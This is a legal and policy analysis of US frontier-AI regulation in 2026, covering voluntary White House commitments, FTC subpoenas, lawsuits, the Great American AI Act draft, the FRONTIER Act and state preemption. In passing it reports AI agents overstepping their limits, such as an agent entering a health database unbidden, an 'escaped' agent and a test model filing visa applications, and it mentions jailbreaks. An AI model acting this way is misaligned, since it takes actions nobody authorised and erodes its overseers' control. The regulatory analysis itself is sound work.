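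Rules on particular uses do little better. A law on software used for hiring or lending doesn't apply to an agent that gets into a health database without being told to. If the agent is still in a developer's laboratory, it has no deployer, and only the developer can contain it. A legislature could write a use rule requiring anyone who operates an autonomous agent to limit its access and monitor what it does. During testing, that rule would bind the developer, as a development rule would.

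People harmed by an agent can still sue for negligence, but they first have to learn what happened, which took about three months in the Australian case. That delay is a strong argument for requiring developers to report incidents, including those that injure nobody. The argument for licensing is weaker, since the known effects were limited and OpenAI stopped training without being ordered to. Still, the company itself decided how serious the problem was and when it was safe to resume.

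### Promises to the White House

The federal government responded to these incidents mainly by asking companies for promises. At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which included independent audits and stronger internal controls. Trump called it "morally binding". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* concluded that the country would continue to rely on self-regulation.

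Trump then created the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Its charter, adopted on October 15, gave it 120 days, or until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle the technology. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force would commission a study of three kinds of risk. Two of them, cyberattacks and biological threats, had been on the government's list of risks for years. The third, "model control and accountability", covers agents that act on their own.

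The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". They planned a system for reporting breaches, hacks and jailbreaks to the government, but did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first meeting. The system could cover far more events than California's SB 53, whose narrow definitions left out the Hugging Face breach. California can fine companies that fail to report, though, while nobody had explained what the task force would do to them.

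In December each of the six companies agreed that by December 31 it would form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls, and that by the end of January it would have minimum internal standards in place. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Still, all six had agreed to an outside audit, a requirement California had dropped from SB 1047's successor a year earlier.

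### Consumer law as a substitute

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had legal powers that the task force lacked. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reports that it wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and made similar demands of people at other AI companies. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the task force, which *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) describes. The companies were therefore making voluntary promises to an official whose agency was investigating some of them.

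The FTC can act against business practices that are deceptive or unfair. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. If a developer falsely advertised that it monitored all its agents, the commission would have a fairly ordinary case. A practice is unfair if it causes consumers a substantial injury that they could not reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. If an escaped agent copied a person's health records, that person could not have avoided it, but the commission would have to show that the injury was substantial.

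This law applies whether the harm began in training or in use, but it gives developers little advance guidance on what precautions to take. The commission usually can't fine a company for a first violation of the general ban. It often settles instead, and a settlement can impose security programmes and outside audits for up to 20 years. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The FTC could therefore write development rules for one company at a time, without a vote in Congress.

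On November 12, Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy organisation, and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

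Those warnings are some evidence that the companies knew of the danger, but not that any particular training run is unfair to consumers. A judge may also hesitate to stop an industry because of predictions that experts dispute. Private plaintiffs must show that they have already lost money or property because of the practice, which is difficult when the feared catastrophe has not occurred. The order they want would be stricter than SB 1047 or any of the state laws that followed it, and would rest on a general statute that California's legislators did not write with AI in mind.

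## June to December 2026: competing bills in Congress

The Trump administration relied on export law and voluntary promises partly because Congress had given it no statute designed for frontier models. From June 2026, members of both parties tried to write one. Most of their proposals would give frontier developers new federal duties and limit what the states can require. To set that limit, the drafters had to distinguish developing a model from using it.

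### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft, which sponsors circulate for comment before introducing a bill. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws. Trahan had wanted more oversight of AI, and wrote that the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview persuaded her to back the draft.

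The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) would give frontier developers federal duties much like those in California, New York and Illinois. In exchange, it would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model".

The federal duties would apply to companies that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had over $50 million in revenue the previous year. Those with over $500 million would also have to publish a safety framework and hire outside auditors. Fines could reach $1 million per day for each violation.

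The draft defines a critical safety incident more broadly than California's SB 53 does. As the Future of Privacy Forum points out, an incident would not have to cause any harm. The term would cover any loss of control of a frontier model and any failure of the measures meant to limit its risks. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach, but only if the models involved had exceeded 10^26 operations.

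CAISI would write the detailed rules for auditors and oversee them. Its authorised budget would rise from $15 million to $100 million a year, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. State attorneys general could also enforce the federal rules, but a federal lawsuit over the same violation would put a state's case on hold.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) argues that the draft's main advantage over the state laws is that it gives the Commerce Department the power to write regulations. Under SB 53 a company can publish a framework with almost no content, as Bullock says xAI did. The department could set a minimum standard for these frameworks, and it has far more experience of complex regulation than any state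 agency. The benefit depends on whether officials use the power, and Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had generally been sceptical of concerns about AI safety.

He also found the whistleblower protection too weak. It would cover employees who report a violation of federal law, whom California law already protects, but not those who report a serious danger that breaks no law.

### Auditors with a licence

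The draft would require each large developer to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private auditor licensed by CAISI. Illinois's auditors check whether a company has complied with the law. An IVO would also judge whether the company's precautions were good enough, which none of the three state laws requires anyone to do.

Precautions are adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. Read literally, this standard is weaker than SB 1047's duty of reasonable care. Suppose the model in the earlier example, with an expected harm of $1 billion a year, brings benefits worth $20 billion a year. Its developer would pass even if it had refused to buy the $100 million safeguard that removed the danger. SB 1047 would normally require that safeguard, because it costs a tenth of the harm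 it prevents. CAISI's regulations might make the test stricter, but a developer could argue in court that they went beyond the statute.

Developers would choose and pay their own auditors. Bullock expects this arrangement to cause problems under the Illinois law, because auditors who compete for customers have a reason to be lenient. CAISI could discourage leniency with rules on conflicts of interest and by revoking licences. But the draft would also remove one reason for auditors to be strict, because victims of a catastrophe could not sue a licensed auditor for negligence. They would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and an auditor who had followed the rules could not be guilty of it.

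Bullock also found no clear requirement that companies act on an auditor's advice, although CAISI could penalise them for failing to hire an auditor or for withholding records. The audit system would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. The first audits would not be due until a year after enactment, so companies might face only two years of them.

### Four state laws and one word

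The draft's effect on the states depends on how it defines "development". The definition covers what a developer does to a model before deployment, including setting the goals of training, adjusting the weights, and deciding whether the model is safe enough to release. Anyone who fine-tunes an existing model counts as its developer. States could still enforce laws of general applicability, common-law remedies such as negligence claims, and rules on activities "upon or after" deployment.

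The ban covers models of every size, but the federal duties begin at 10^26 operations. States would therefore lose control over the development of many models that the federal government would not regulate either.

SB 53 is the easiest case for preemption. Trahan's office says the draft would "federalize" it along with the New York and Illinois laws, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also concludes that the clause could preempt all three. The wording still leaves some doubt. SB 53 requires a company to publish a transparency report when it releases a model, and California could argue that publishing the report is an activity that takes place upon deployment. The argument would probably fail, because the draft's stated purpose is to replace state regulation of model development and the report concerns tests done before release.

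California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. It has no size threshold, so it applies to startups and open-source developers as well as to OpenAI. Trahan's office and Bullock agree that the draft would override it. AB 2013 does not tell anyone how to train a model, so the sponsors' position implies that a law that "specifically regulates" development need not give direct orders about training. The draft would also leave smaller developers with no equivalent federal duty.

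Texas bans the development of AI systems intended solely to produce child sexual abuse material. Trahan's office says that general laws on such material would survive, and Texas could still prosecute people who make or share the images. But the ban applies specifically to AI, and it applies before anyone has used the system. Bullock concludes that the draft would almost certainly override the ban, and he seems to be right, although a separate rule against distributing such a system should survive. Texas could then no longer act against someone who had built such a system but had not yet used it to make an image or given anyone else a copy.

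Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act, one of many state laws meant to protect children who use chatbots, is the hardest case. It places duties on the companies that operate the chatbots. If such a law forbids chatbots from encouraging self-harm, a company that can comply by adding a filter to a finished model is changing how it offers a product, which states may regulate. But if filters miss too much and the company has to retrain the model, the law in effect regulates how the company develops it. Whether the law regulates development could therefore differ between two companies, or change as filters improve.

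### A precedent about pigs

Bullock expects courts to look at what a state law does, not just at its wording. He relies mainly on *National Meat Association v. Harris*, a 2012 Supreme Court case. Federal law barred states from adding their own requirements for how slaughterhouses operate. California banned the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk when they arrived, and defended the ban as a rule about sales. The court unanimously rejected that defence because the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". If the defence had succeeded, any state could have controlled slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat produced in ways it disliked.

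The same reasoning applies to a state ban on selling chatbots trained in a certain way. It would stop states from evading the draft by the most obvious method, rewriting a rule on training as a rule on release.

Two features of the draft suggest that courts would preempt less than they did in *Harris*. The draft explicitly protects state rules on the distribution, offering and use of AI products, while the federal meat law had no similar protection. The phrase "specifically regulating" is also fairly narrow, and no court has interpreted it because no existing preemption statute uses it. Bullock acknowledges both points and expects some laws that affect development indirectly to survive. But he thinks a law is at risk of preemption if a company can realistically comply only by changing how it develops its models.

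Parts of his list are less convincing. He says the draft would almost certainly override Colorado's SB 189. It could override the law's requirement that developers document their systems. But the law's other main duties, to notify people about automated decisions and offer human review, fall on businesses that use the technology, and the draft expressly protects rules on use.

Bullock worries most that the draft would bar future state laws regulating AI development. He expects the risks of AI to grow between 2027 and 2029 and to make stricter state laws politically possible. California's SB 27, which has a lower compute threshold, may be an early example. He concludes that the draft would do more harm than good as written, and that Congress should pass a version with stronger federal powers and narrower preemption.

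### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23, the sponsors moved the provisions on frontier models from the nearly 300-page draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Its number is H.R. 9925 (Restrepo 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*).

Obernolte (2026), in *FRONTIER Act*, divides developers into three tiers:

- Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
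- A company that has also spent at least $1 billion on AI development and earned over $50 million in the past 36 months must publish a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department and have an annual audit of whether it follows the framework.
- A company that has spent at least $10 billion and earned over $5 billion in that period must also have a licensed IVO assess at least every six months whether its precautions are adequate.

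*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that about five companies would fall in the top tier. It supports the removal of the revenue test from the lowest tier, because under the June draft a well-funded laboratory with no sales could have trained frontier models without any duties. But such a laboratory would still avoid the framework and the audits however much it spent, because the higher tiers require both spending and revenue.

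Without a revenue test, the lowest tier might also include some very small developers. The bill counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning. On one reading, the student in the earlier example, who slightly alters a large open-weight model, could therefore have to produce a transparency report or face fines of up to $1 million a day. The Commerce Department could interpret the definition to exclude such cases, but the bill's text should not depend on that.

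By contrast, the rich laboratory in the earlier example of three developers would have no duties under the bill. Over three years it spends $24 billion on research and earns $9 billion, well above both thresholds for the top tier, but its best model took too little computation to train (4 × 10^25 operations) for the bill to apply. Kaplan's account of Anthropic's 2026 models shows that such efficient training is realistic, although a single larger model would be enough to bring a company under the bill.

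Officials could not correct this, because the bill lets the Commerce Department raise the compute threshold but not lower it. When it raises the threshold, the department must consider improvements in algorithmic efficiency, even though these are a reason to lower it.

The FRONTIER Act closes one of the gaps in California's SB 53, whose definition of catastrophic risk arguably leaves out cyberattacks that a person directs. The Act includes help with a "cyber weapon", so it could cover a model that helped a criminal build one, if the damage was large enough and the help was not publicly available.

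Another weakness is that the requirement for licensed auditors does not take effect until a year after the Commerce Department first licenses an auditor able to take on a client. If no applicant qualified, or officials were slow to approve one, the largest developers would undergo only the simpler compliance audit.

### Power to stop a model

The FRONTIER Act would also let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Lutnick lacked this power in June, when he used export law against Anthropic's Fable 5.

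The secretary could start with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. The developer would first get a warning and a chance to fix the problem, unless the secretary decided the danger was too urgent. The provisional order would last up to 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and a decision would be due within 30 days. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only by making new findings. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

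These rules are much clearer than the export controls, but they would not necessarily be gentler. Lutnick's restrictions on Fable 5 lasted 18 days. Except on constitutional grounds, no court could review a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one. For the hypothetical model that earns $100 million a month in gross profit, a full provisional order would cost:

1.5 months × $100 million = $150 million

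The secretary would also need a stronger case than the public evidence against Fable 5. The bill uses the same threshold for a catastrophe as SB 53, and less capable models could also find the flaws that Amazon's researchers had gotten Fable 5 to find. Under the bill, officials who feared a broader jailbreak would have had to explain why the danger was imminent.

The bill would bar any official, including the president, from using other means to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office describes the new procedure as the only one available for that purpose. But an official could give another reason. Lutnick's letter cited a rule about foreign military intelligence, and a future secretary might claim to be concerned about the spread of technology to China rather than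 a catastrophe. A judge would then have to decide what the official's real reason was.

### Preemption by subject

The FRONTIER Act bars states from imposing new duties on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits related to that risk, and reports of safety incidents. These subjects, rather than the word "development", determine which state laws it preempts. The Act expressly protects state laws on harm to children, general state laws, and most state rules for businesses and people who use AI.

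This approach settles most of the difficult cases and would put only the frontier laws at risk. California could keep AB 2013, because a summary of training data is not normally a disclosure about catastrophic risk. Texas could keep its ban on building systems to produce child abuse material, and Idaho its chatbot law.

It is not completely clear whether the clause would override existing state laws. Trahan's office says it is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. But the clause bars states from enforcing laws that impose "new" obligations, and SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that analysed the bill favourably, describes it as taking precedence over new state laws. Congress could delete the word "new" if it wants to replace the existing laws.

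The clause also does not clearly prevent states from enacting two duties proposed in SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care and to be able to shut their models down. Neither duty is about the listed subjects of disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Opponents of state regulation may not like this gap, though a court might still find that such a law conflicted with the federal scheme. Unlike the ban in the June draft, the new clause has no end date.

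### The Senate negotiations

By September a group of senators was considering a stronger law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report citing two Senate aides and two other people with knowledge of the talks. The bill would give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care, requiring them to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of some unsafe models, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

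Republican majority leader
 John Thune, Ted Cruz and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar led the talks. In 2025 Cruz had tried to stop states from regulating AI and had offered no federal rules for developers, but he now said he was working on catastrophic risks involving biological and nuclear threats. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models. The senators had not agreed on who would run the tests or how much power the government would have.

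California dropped SB 1047's duty of care when it wrote SB 53. A federal duty of care would answer OpenAI's objection that states should not handle national security risks, but not the complaint that nobody knows in advance how much care is enough. The senators had not published any text by mid-September, so outsiders could not tell whether injured people or only the government could sue over a breach.

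### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, considered audits and emergency orders insufficient. In September they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw AI far more capable than people, and any system with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. These details come from an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), whose title states the main objection to the bill.

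That objection concerns the precursor traits more than the ban itself. A law that took effect only after someone had built a superintelligent system might come too late, so legislators have to prohibit something that appears earlier. The earlier a trait appears, the more likely existing products are to have it already. In November Casar named a narrower goal for the next Congress, a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. That ban would still need a careful definition, because developers already use AI to write much of their code.

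The ban is the clearest example of a development rule in the debate, since it would apply even to a laboratory that never released its model. It would be hard to justify under the marginal risk test, which requires evidence of the harm a model adds. Its supporters could answer that nobody could safely collect that evidence for superintelligence.

The other three proposals are easier to compare:

| | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act | Senate draft |
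|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Over 10^26 operations and $50 million in revenue; more duties above $500 million | Over 10^26 operations; more duties for companies with high spending and revenue | Developers of the most advanced models |
| Main duties | Frameworks, incident reports, audits | The same, with adequacy assessed only at the largest companies | Duty of care; testing under negotiation |
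| Power to block a model | None | Emergency orders | Yes, with court review |
| State laws | No laws specifically on model development for three years | No new duties on three listed subjects, with no end date | Overridden, to an undecided extent |
| Last known stage | Discussion draft, June | Introduced in the House, July | Under negotiation, September |

### Who should do the testing

OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal law in June, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines. CAISI would have to evaluate each frontier model before release but could not block it, and the developer could release the model if CAISI missed a deadline. The strength of the requirement would therefore depend on CAISI's staff and equipment. If each review took eight weeks and the deadline came after six, the company could release every model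 before CAISI finished evaluating it.

The blueprint would leave developers liable for severe harms, with no general immunity for those that had passed an evaluation. This would give them a reason to take bad results seriously even though CAISI could not stop a release. The incentive would be weaker for a disaster that cost more than the company was worth.

OpenAI wanted a new industry of private assessors, which the House bills also propose. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, points out that there are only about five frontier laboratories, and that government testers might be faster and more independent. ARI agrees that the government should do the work at first, because no private market exists yet. Private assessors could take over gradually, but ARI wants officials to approve them and always keep the power to act themselves. Starting with government testers seems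 safer, provided Congress pays for enough staff. A licensed industry with only about five customers would leave each auditor heavily dependent on one or two of them.

Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, which put its position closer to the FRONTIER Act than to OpenAI's blueprint. But both House texts used a compute threshold ten times higher than the one Anthropic recommended for large developers.

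Some safety advocates objected to the June draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one group complained the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". House Democrats' AI commission said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Bullock replied that most other federal bills were much weaker, and that without legislation the government would keep improvising, as it had with Fable 5.

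White House officials and their allies in Congress were still exploring ways to preempt some state laws and had discussed combining this with other priorities, according to *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026), an opinion article in Fortune. The article argues that Congress was wasting effort on the powers of the states and should judge a federal framework by whether it improves oversight of advanced AI. But preemption and oversight are hard to separate, because a weak federal law that displaces stronger state laws can reduce oversight.

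The House bills resemble an older proposal from the free-market side, a draft statute by Dean Ball that would have given the federal government control over developers' duties and left the states in charge of uses, deployments and general laws. Ball argued that a patchwork of state rules on training and release would particularly burden startups and open-source projects. By the summer of 2026 the main dispute in Congress had shifted from whether federal law should regulate frontier development to how strictly it should do so, and how much the states should give up in return.

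### Public opinion and the midterm elections

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, a poll published in October 2026, found that 64 percent of adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, and only 8 percent thought development was too slow. In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73 percent were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data. These results suggest that politicians would risk little political support by backing some control over development. They do not show whether voters prefer audits, a power to block models or a ban, and few voters are likely to have a view on the scope of preemption.

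Smith (2026) writes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that AI was rarely a leading issue in the November midterm campaigns. The result may still affect AI law, because Democrats won control of both chambers from January 2027. Smith expects Democratic control to make a federal standard and tougher oversight more likely, but not to end the patchwork of state laws.

In early December none of these proposals had become law. Any bill that Congress has not passed before its new members take office in January will lapse, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act and the superintelligence ban would have to reintroduce them. Cruz will no longer lead the Commerce Committee once Democrats control the Senate. President Trump can still veto a bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber. A law in 2027 will therefore probably need support from both parties, and its sponsors will again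 have to decide how much state power to give up in exchange for federal rules.
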